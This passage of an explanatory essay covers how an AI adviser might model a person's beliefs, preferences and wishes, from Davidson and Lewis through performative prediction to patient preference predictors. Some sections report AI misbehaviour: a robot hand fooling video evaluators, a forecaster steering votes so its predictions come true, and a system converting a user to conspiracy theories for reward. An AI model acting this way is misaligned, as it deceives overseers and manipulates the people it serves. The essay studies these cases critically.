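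Donald Davidson extended the problem from translation to belief. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (Davidson, 1974) argues that an interpreter who starts out knowing neither what speakers mean nor what they believe has to work out both at the same time. If the official says that a severe flood is unlikely, she may think the risk is low or, as Ruth might, define "severe" narrowly. The adviser could work out her meaning or her belief if it knew the other, but it can't get either from her sentence alone.

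Davidson's solution relies on the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly rational and mostly right. This rules out many bizarre interpretations, such as one in which an official wants disasters but always frustrates her own plans. But an adviser that applied the principle too generously would explain away the official's real mistakes. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity", under which interpreters consider what they would believe and want in the speaker's circumstances. This suits an adviser better because it allows for understandable errors, such as an estimate based on an old survey.

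In *Radical interpretation* (1974), David Lewis gave the interpreter far more evidence. The task is to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl. As Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), we may know every physical fact about Karl, but nothing directly about his mind or what his words mean. Lewis's preferred method first uses charity and assumptions about rationality to find Karl's beliefs and desires, then uses those about speech to work out what his words mean.

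*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) explains why an interpretation can fit a person's behaviour without being correct. An interpretation assigns each way the world might be a probability and a value, which represent how likely the person thinks it is and how much they would like it. Suppose that two possible worlds would always give the person the same evidence and lead them to act in the same way, but that in one of them everything the person never sees is horrible. Swapping the probabilities and values of the two worlds does not change which actions serve the person best. An interpretation on which the person confidently expects hidden horrors, and likes them, therefore fits their behaviour as well as a sensible one does. Lewis calls such interpretations "preposterous and perverse".

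To solve this, he proposes that some properties are more natural than others, and that a good interpretation favours thoughts about the natural ones. An interpreter should try "blue" as the meaning of a word, for example, before trying some contrived mixture of blue and green. He regards naturalness as an objective feature of the world, so it would give the interpreter something like the "reasonable" language that Armstrong and Mindermann need. Philosophers who doubt that some properties are objectively more natural than others will see this as another assumption.

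*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) adds that Lewis had posed the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", since Karl is not the only one of his kind. An adviser can likewise start from what is known about other people when it interprets the official, although she may differ from them in the respect that matters.

### What researchers assume in practice

Economists and computer scientists have inferred people's wants from behaviour for decades, usually by assuming that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, notes that many reward functions can explain the same choices even under this assumption. Researchers can infer beliefs if they know the rewards, but can infer rewards only if they make assumptions about beliefs. For example, the adviser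 can tell from the official's votes only that she requires ten dollars of prevented damage for each dollar of cost. If it knows that she puts the chance of a flood at 30%, it can calculate that she values a dollar for schools at $3 of damage. If it knows instead that she values a dollar for schools at $1 of damage, it can calculate that she puts the chance at 10%.

With suitable assumptions, the method can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The assumptions probably fit drivers fairly well, since most want to arrive soon and know something about the roads. They probably fit voters deciding on a flood barrier less well, since that decision depends on rarer events and more contested values.

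An observer who makes weaker assumptions about a person is less likely to be wrong but can infer less about what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If an observer assumes only that she eventually does about as well as she could have, it can identify her preferred action in each situation but can learn nothing general about how she ranks the others. It might learn that the official prefers no barrier without learning whether she would prefer a cheap barrier to an expensive one. An observer can infer much more with the Boltzmann rule, because the rule assumes that people make worse errors less often. But the paper notes that this rule does not capture the limits of human rationality.

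Even a narrow question about a person's bias can be impossible to answer from her choices alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only her choices. Suppose the official hires one of two repair firms each month. Firm A does 70% of its jobs well and firm B does 40%. She recognises 80% of good jobs as good but mistakes 10% of bad jobs for good ones. Firm A's work therefore looks good to her 59% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and firm B's looks good 38% of the time. An unbiased official whose firms actually did 59% and 38% of their jobs well would hire them in the same pattern, so no test based only on her choices could do better than guessing whether she is biased. An adviser that could also inspect the repairs would have a much better chance of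 finding out.

Intervening can help detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that if someone is already confident in an option, an observer can identify this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. A biased person will explain the failures away and stay with the option when an unbiased person would give it up. The test can't detect a fixed bias in someone who recognises every failure, because she will react just as an unbiased person does. An adviser shouldn't sabotage repairs to test the official, but it could show her real failures that she hasn't seen and watch whether she reconsiders. The proof also assumes that the person follows one of two known rules, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies.

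### Modelling what an evaluator believes

Some ambiguity disappears if an adviser already knows what a person believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to people who train AI systems by rating their behaviour. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be grasping the ball. A system that took the ratings literally would learn to hold its hand in front of the ball. A system with accurate information about the evaluators' beliefs could infer that they approved of grasping.

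Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. An evaluator's rating is then a weighted sum:

rating = sum of (amount of each feature she believes is present × value she places on it)

If the system knows a person's ratings and beliefs, it can solve for their values. In one example, a child rates four stories that contain different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. They give four equations with four unknowns, which have a single solution: the child values non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1, moral lessons at −1 and rule-breaking at −2.

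The values remain ambiguous when they could change in a way that affects how good some behaviour really is without affecting any rating. Lang and Forré write the ambiguity as

Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

V is the set of values the person might have. E converts values into ratings, given her beliefs, and ker(E) contains every change in values that leaves all the ratings the same. Λ converts those changes into differences in how good the behaviour really is. If those differences are always zero, the model is "complete", and the ratings determine how good every behaviour is by her standards.

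Another of their examples shows how a model can be incomplete. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since she never believes she is looking at a flaw, her ratings can't show what she thinks of flaws, and a system might even infer that she likes them. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw removes the ambiguity, although she still misses the other. Similarly, if the official never notices that some flood plans leave the hospital unprotected, her ratings of those plans won't show how much she cares about the hospital. The adviser could include a plan in which the omission is obvious.

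Lang and Forré's result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it assumes that the system knows the evaluator's beliefs and that she gives higher ratings to what she values more. An official who reliably gave higher ratings to the plans she wanted less would still mislead the system. The result shows how much a system can infer about a person's values when such assumptions are true.

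Nobody knows which features a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement, "belief model covering". One model covers another if, for any values a person could have in the second, some values in the first produce the same ratings and the same judgements of how good each behaviour really is. The official may think about "safe neighbourhoods" while her adviser represents the depth of water in every street. The adviser's model could cover hers if her idea of safety can be expressed in terms of those depths, both for what a plan would really do and for what she believes it would do. If a covering model is also complete, the adviser can infer her values correctly without knowing which concepts she uses.

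Meeting one of these conditions makes the other harder to meet. A more detailed model is more likely to cover hers, but it also leaves more for her ratings to determine. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that moves around a small grid and presses a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so some mirror-image positions look identical to her. A model that allows her to value those positions differently is ambiguous. Assuming that she values them equally removes the ambiguity, but her ratings could never have confirmed that assumption.

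Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal states of a capable language model. One version would represent what an AI system actually did, and another what the evaluator thinks it did. They suggest creating the second by telling the model to think like a human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They have not tested these ideas, and they acknowledge that a model can imitate a person in its answers without doing so in its internal states. An AI adviser told to read a flood plan as the official would might give her likely answer while its internal states still represented the unprotected hospital she had missed. It would then interpret her approval of the plan as a sign that she didn't care about the hospital.

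## Would more information make the model complete?

The adviser could avoid that last mistake if it learned that the official had overlooked the hospital. More information could fill many gaps in a user model. An adviser may not know that she grew up beside the river, or that the city's last flood project cost twice its budget, but it could learn both from a longer conversation. Digital twins also improved with more information, as long as it was relevant to the question.

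Other gaps could remain after any number of conversations. Her behaviour would still fit several accounts of what she wants. She may have no settled view for the adviser to discover, or she may be wrong about her own reasons. And once she knows what the adviser expects of her, she may act differently.

### Views that people form as they answer

When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, people changed about a fifth of their answers. Carelessness may explain some of those changes. But psychologists have also found that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, so their answers depend partly on how they are asked.

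Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, trace this idea to experiments in which people evaluated the same options in different ways. In their best-known experiments, participants chose which of two bets they would rather play, and separately named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The other gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but many people chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods were at fault, but they found the same reversals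 when they ran their own version with real money in 1979.

A likely reason is that people think mostly about the odds when they choose, and mostly about the prize when they name a sum of money. Suppose the city could build either a low embankment, which would almost certainly prevent a little damage, or the barrier, which might prevent a great deal. The official might pick the embankment if the adviser asked her to choose, but name a larger sum for the barrier if it asked what each was worth.

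With enough data, a model could learn to predict both answers. Those predictions still wouldn't show which project she prefers, because neither way of asking is obviously the right one. Slovic argues in *The construction of preference* that such reversals raise difficult questions about the nature of human values. An adviser that records only her choice will simplify its model of her without making it more accurate.

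People don't make up all their preferences on the spot, though. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and relatively persistent abstract values. They also cite research on how choosing an option can lead people to value it more, which happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. An official who has defended school budgets for twenty years probably brings a firm view of them to any conversation. But if she has never thought about who should pay for flood defences, she may form her view while answering the adviser's question about a national grant. The question would then have helped create the objection to the cost that the adviser was trying to detect.

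### Reasons that people get wrong

To learn why the official opposes the barrier, an adviser will usually ask her. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about such things as the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with general theories about what would plausibly cause them.

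Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. One reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection should reveal. A shopper may be right that one pair felt smoother to her, for instance, without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

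The stocking study also can't show which shoppers were influenced by position, since some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

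Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted the original face, such as a smile when the picture in their hand showed someone solemn, so at least some of the explanations contained traces of the real choice.

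Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Hall (2010) reports a similar result for tastes and smells, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These choices matter much less than a vote on a flood barrier, but in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found the same effect with moral opinions, and many participants argued for the opposite of the position they had just marked on a form.

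The official may therefore sincerely give the adviser a reason that did not cause her vote, and if asked to elaborate, she might only give more reasons of the same kind. But with other evidence, a model of a person can include facts that the person doesn't know about herself. Nisbett and Wilson detected the effect of position, which no shopper was aware of, by comparing the choices of many people. An adviser could likewise notice that the official rejects projects whenever the cost appears on the first page, even if she has never noticed this herself.

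### Users who steer the model

More observation helps less if the official changes her behaviour because the adviser is observing her. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a music player they had built to test whether people do this. They gave their 750 participants different descriptions of how the player's algorithm learned their tastes. Participants told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time.

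Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. This suggests that they were trying to influence their recommendations, rather than simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants said they tried to influence their recommendations on real platforms too. Some ignored songs they liked, to avoid getting too many similar ones.

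The official could easily do the same. If every request for a recheck brought her another page of flood statistics, she might stop asking. An adviser that didn't know why she had stopped would take her silence to mean she had accepted the risk estimate, and would become more confident in this mistake the longer she stayed silent.

Steering can also improve the result. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) had 21 people help a program look for the highest point on a curve. The participants could see the curve, but the program had to get its height from them, one point at a time. Many gave false answers, such as exaggerating the height of one point so that the program would explore the area beside it. On average, the program found higher points with the participants' answers than with truthful ones, and found them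 sooner. Most participants had a technical background, and all could watch the program's estimate change after each answer. In a small pilot without that display, people steered much less effectively.

An adviser could try to allow for steering. Katt and Kaski, in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, do this by applying the Boltzmann rule to feedback:

P(feedback) ∝ exp(τ × value to the user of what the system would then believe)

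Here τ plays the same role as β did earlier, so a higher τ means the user steers more reliably. To use this rule, the system needs to know how the user thinks the system learns. Users with an accurate picture of the system steered it to better solutions, while those with a false picture made its performance worse. The adviser therefore has to model what the official believes about the adviser, and it may have very little evidence of those beliefs.

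### Predictions that defeat themselves

Someone who dislikes being predictable may go further and do the opposite of whatever the adviser expects. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that under certain conditions nobody can rationally predict what such a person will do, even if the prediction is kept secret from her. He assumed that she chooses rationally and that proving the predictor wrong matters more to her than any difference between her options. He also assumed that she knows all the information the predictor uses and can work out what follows from it before she must choose.

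Suppose the adviser's information implies that the official will vote no. She has the same information, so she works out the same prediction and votes yes. She would defy a prediction of a yes vote in the same way. The information must therefore be partly false or imply no prediction. Telling the adviser that she is a contrarian doesn't help, because she knows that too. However many times the adviser reverses its prediction, she will work out the final one and defy it. Scriven did not think this made her vote uncaused, since somebody could still explain it fully afterwards.

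In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson point out that Scriven's argument relies on an unstated assumption that both the adviser and the official have time to finish calculating. The adviser has to work out what the official will do after copying its calculation, and she has to copy all of it, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. There may be no amounts that are enough for both. If only the adviser finishes, the official can't defy the prediction, and it comes true. If the adviser doesn't finish, it has to guess, but a more powerful adviser might have succeeded.

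Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that both the predictor and the person being predicted could finish their calculations. They accepted that for any possible predictor, there is some possible person it cannot predict. But it does not follow that there could be a person whom no possible predictor could predict, which is what Scriven wanted to show.

An official with eleven minutes to spare can't reproduce a large language model's calculations, so she is unlikely to defeat a prediction she hasn't seen. But if she is shown a prediction of how she will vote and is determined to prove it wrong, she can vote the other way without calculating anything.

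### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

A forecast can survive publication if it gives a probability and people react to it gradually. Suppose the adviser publishes the chance that the whole council will approve the barrier. The likelier approval looks, the harder the barrier's opponents campaign. If the adviser announces a probability q, the true probability becomes

0.8 − 0.5q

An announcement of 80% therefore lowers the chance of approval to 40%, and an announcement of 40% would raise it to 60%. To be right, the adviser needs a probability that stays true once it has been announced:

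q = 0.8 − 0.5q, so q = 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53

If the adviser announces a 53% chance of approval, the chance is 53%. Announcing certain approval makes the chance 30%, and announcing certain rejection makes it 80%, so both of those forecasts do badly.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain the idea with a square. The bottom edge shows every forecast from 0 to 1, and the height shows the outcome each forecast would cause. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the forecast and the outcome are equal. A line drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal somewhere,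 and the forecast at that point will come true.

The proof requires the outcome to change without jumps as the forecast changes. An official might vote yes whenever the forecast puts the chance of a yes below 50%, and no otherwise. Her line runs along the top of the square, drops to the bottom at 50% and never touches the diagonal, so no probability is correct for her. Scriven made the same objection to Simon, arguing that some voters may change sides exactly when a poll shows a candidate passing 50%.

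A correct forecast may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

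Sometimes a forecaster can find the right figure by trial and error. If the council faced many similar votes, the adviser could announce 80%, observe that 40% of the projects passed, and announce 40% next time. Repeating this would lead to 60%, 50% and 55%, with each error half the size of the one before. But if the true probability were 100% minus the announced figure, the same method would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although 50% would be correct.

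Companies that retrain a model on recent data often follow this procedure without intending to, because the model's earlier predictions have already influenced those data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. They showed that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour changes little enough when the model changes, given some conditions on how the system measures its errors. A model is stable if no alternative would better fit the data that result from its use.

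*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the need for gradual responses by letting the forecaster choose at random between several forecasts. With the contrarian official, for example, the adviser could switch randomly between 49% and 51%. She would vote yes about half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average. The method passes tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike, but anyone who looked at the 49% forecasts separately would see that she voted yes after every one. The error also shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. An official who votes on only a few large projects a year would retire before the adviser had made enough forecasts.

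### Advice that changes what people want

A forecast can be well calibrated because the forecaster has made it come true. Suppose the undecided members of the council follow the adviser's forecast, so that whatever probability it announces becomes the true one. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but no more informative than a coin toss, while a forecast of 100% is also correct and leaves no doubt about the result. Perdomo proves that a forecast can, like the 50% one here, pass every test of calibration and still have the largest average error that any forecast could have had.

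Bank runs have the same structure. Palacio-Vera uses the term "trackers" for people who do what they expect others to do. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where no correct private forecast was possible.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a system can become good at prediction either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A company that judged its adviser only by accuracy would reward both. In the example, the adviser would do best by announcing 100% or 0%, which would in effect decide the vote.

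An adviser can also change what people want, not only what they do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Bob never wants an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if the system shows him some, he becomes one and then wants it to always show them to him. His reward function therefore depends on something the system controls.

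The system has to decide which of Bob's preferences to satisfy. If it counts his satisfaction at each moment, showing him a conspiracy theory loses 100 points the first time and gains 100 points every time after that, so over more than two steps the best policy is to convert him. If the system instead uses the preferences he had at the start, it will leave him alone if he starts in his natural state, but keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either allowed influence that people might well object to or was so restrictive that in many situations the system could only do nothing.

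A complete model of Bob would not solve this problem. It would predict exactly what each version of him wants and how to turn one into the other, but it would not show which version the system should serve. We can't tell from the numbers either, because the same numbers could describe an official who hates reading flood surveys until an adviser teaches her how, and who is then glad that she can. Most people would welcome that change, or at least object to it much less than to Bob's.

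Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose wants change. Kanwal and Tran would judge an AI system partly by whether people endorse, on reflection, how their preferences have changed. This test would rule out some manipulation, but Bob might sincerely endorse his conversion afterward.

### Must the model always be partial?

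Some limits on how well a person can be modelled have been proved, but they are narrow. A person who is able and determined to defy an announced yes-or-no prediction can always make it false. Every predictor with limited computing power would fail to predict some possible person. And no one can infer what a person wants from their behaviour without making assumptions about how people choose. These results do not show that an adviser must fail to predict an ordinary official who does not want to surprise it, particularly if it does not disclose its prediction.

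Studies of ordinary people show that they change their answers, misreport their reasons and adjust their behaviour to suit an algorithm, but how much they do so varies with the person and the subject. Researchers have not established an upper limit on how accurate a model could be. A future model might predict the official's inconsistent answers very well, including how each one depends on the wording of the question. But if she has no settled preference, there would be no single correct entry for "what she prefers".

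An incomplete model can still be useful, because an adviser only needs to know what affects its advice. Suppose the adviser has time to show the official either the flood records, which would help if she doubts the risk, or a cheaper design, which would help if she minds the cost. If it knows nothing about her reasons, it will choose the right document half the time. If it is 75% sure that she doubts the risk, and its confidence is well calibrated, it will choose correctly 75% of the time. Asking her about the national grant first would raise that to about 83%, on the probabilities assumed earlier. The adviser doesn't need to know where she grew up or what she thinks about anything except the barrier.

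## May a predicted view stand in for the person's own?

An official who gets the wrong document from her adviser can ask for the other one, because she still makes the decision. Suppose she has a stroke a week before the vote and cannot communicate. Her doctors need to know whether she would want them to try to restart her heart if it stopped, and the council would like to know how she would have voted on the barrier. A model of her could predict both answers. The doctors need theirs more urgently because they cannot avoid deciding whether to treat her, while the council can postpone the vote or hold it without her.

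### How well do relatives predict a patient's wishes?

When a patient cannot decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. In many countries the surrogate has to use substituted judgement, deciding as the patient would have. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts this with the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient overall. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen if she had been able to, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the counterfactual question.

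Nobody can check a surrogate's answer with an unconscious patient, so researchers test surrogates on people who can still speak. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their 2006 review of 16 such studies. People said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imaginary situations, for instance in a coma after a major stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and more than 19,000 answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

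*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 72% for that figure. It also reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time about what treatment patients would want in their current state of health, but only 58% of the time about what they would want after developing dementia, when families are more likely to need the answer. Some of the errors may not be the surrogates' fault. People change their answers to ordinary survey questions within two weeks, and a patient who wavers about resuscitation is hard for anyone to predict.

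Even a high score may show little knowledge of the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs in which one scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said yes would have done slightly better. The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

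kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The surrogates also said yes 97.5% of the time, so the two sets of answers would agree by chance about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). That gives a kappa of 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In a scenario about joining one kind of drug trial, kappa was −0.02.

Choosing one's own surrogate doesn't seem to make the surrogate's predictions more accurate. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates whom patients had picked did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference in those studies either, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences or had listened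 to the patient talk about her values.

### From population surveys to a patient's own words

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, and Shalowitz and colleagues found that a rule that ignores the individual did just as well on average. The rule, based on surveys of what most Americans want, predicts that a patient would accept life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would otherwise refuse. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why surrogates beat their usual 68%.

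In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller design, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in many situations. A statistical model would learn how these characteristics relate to the treatments people want. If a patient lost the ability to decide, the model would use her characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

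Suppose 90% of people like the official would refuse long-term ventilation, and the predictor therefore predicts refusal for all of them. If doctors always follow it, they will be right about nine such patients in ten. The tenth would want ventilation, and the prediction will be wrong about her however strongly she wants it.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires, ideally with permission she gave beforehand. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to decide for her, for example how large a part her family should play. The idea resembles iSAGE, which some of the same researchers proposed for moral advice.

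### What have the first tests found?

The personalised predictor remains a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in April 2026, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, that they were still working on a prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, published in October 2025, found that no predictor of any kind had reached clinical use in the 18 years since researchers first suggested one.

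Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and five colleagues built a predictor with conventional machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested it on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. One version used only demographic data, another used facts probably found in a medical record, and a third used more information about personal preferences. All three predicted whether participants would want resuscitation more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. How much of that accuracy reflects knowledge of individuals depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

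A pilot study with a language model shows how easily such scores can mislead. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people in Singapore train a GPT-4o agent. Participants told it which activities mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a fatal illness. For each scenario, they recorded whether they would want resuscitation, and then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons.

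Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 87%. But in nine of those cases the agent had contradicted the choice they had just made, so it matched only 56 of their own choices, or 75%. Guessing the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. The study had 15 participants and used an old model, so the difference between 56 and 53 means very little.

The nine changes of mind matter more. The agent's reasons may have shown participants something they had overlooked, or participants may have deferred to a confident explanation. An unconscious patient can't reconsider or defer, so the 75% is the better guide to how the agent would do in hospital.

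Park and colleagues reported 85% accuracy for digital twins built from interviews, and Earp and colleagues suggest that a similar interview about medical values might produce a predictor far better than most surrogates. However, the 85% is normalised, meaning it was divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest, and the surrogates' 68% is not. Before normalisation, the twins were right about two thirds of the time, on survey questions that mostly had nothing to do with medicine. If patients gave the same answer on a retest 80% of the time, normalising the surrogates' 68% would also give 85%.

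### Would a prediction respect the patient?

The case for a predictor depends partly on who else can speak for the patient. Some patients have nobody, and six of the 15 participants in Singapore could not name a person they would trust with the task. Others have relatives who disagree. Earp and colleagues begin with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A prediction as accurate as a surrogate's might be useful for a patient who has no surrogate. Critics reasonably ask for more than that before doctors use a prediction to overrule a relative or settle a family dispute.

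Surrogates may also welcome help with a decision that many find very distressing. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. They wanted to control how doctors used the prediction, and worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A prediction could also add to the strain if a daughter who disagreed with it felt she had to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to see the prediction, and that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons.

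The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object to the original predictor because it relies on group statistics. On the strongest version of this view, a decision made for someone should use only the reasons and evidence she would have used herself. The official would never have refused a ventilator on the grounds that she was a graduate in her sixties. Her own emails are better evidence by this standard, which is one of the main reasons Earp and his co-authors proposed a personalised version.

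Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that personal data solve the problem. If a patient's messages show what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them and see when she wrote them and whether she was joking, which is context that fine-tuning loses. If the messages show nothing relevant, the language model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, so the prediction again rests on what other people want, even though it sounds like her. Marchegiani would use AI only to search a patient's messages and quote the relevant ones, with their dates and sources.

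Her proposal makes errors much easier to catch, but the dilemma seems too strict, because evidence can be personal and still indirect. A woman who never mentioned ventilators may have written for years about how much she dreaded depending on others. A relative would also need general knowledge about people to predict from this whether she would want a ventilator. Park and colleagues found that interviews slightly improved predictions even on questions where they weren't clearly relevant. A prediction from indirect evidence is weaker evidence than an explicit statement, and doctors should be able to tell which they have.

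Personal records can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model might take the lack of an order to mean that a patient wants doctors to do everything possible, when it could equally mean that she never trusted a doctor enough to discuss it.

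Starke and Jox, who later built their own predictor, objected in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that a language model could not understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues answer that it is useful to know whether a patient would want treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a model could offer reasons for people to assess, such as an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to live on without being able to communicate. But a language model can also produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its prediction. The email would be good evidence even if the model had not used it, because the family could read it.

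A more basic objection is that a prediction is not a choice, but this applies equally to a surrogate's guess. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a prediction by the unconscious official's husband to a model's. He may still have a better claim to decide, because she might have wanted him to. As the philosopher Jakob Mainz points out, patients can care about how others decide for them as well as about which treatment they get. Some would accept a higher risk of error to leave the decision to a spouse. The personalised predictor would try to predict this preference too, but then doctors would be using the model to find out whether she would have wanted them to use it. It would be much better to ask people about this preference while they are well.

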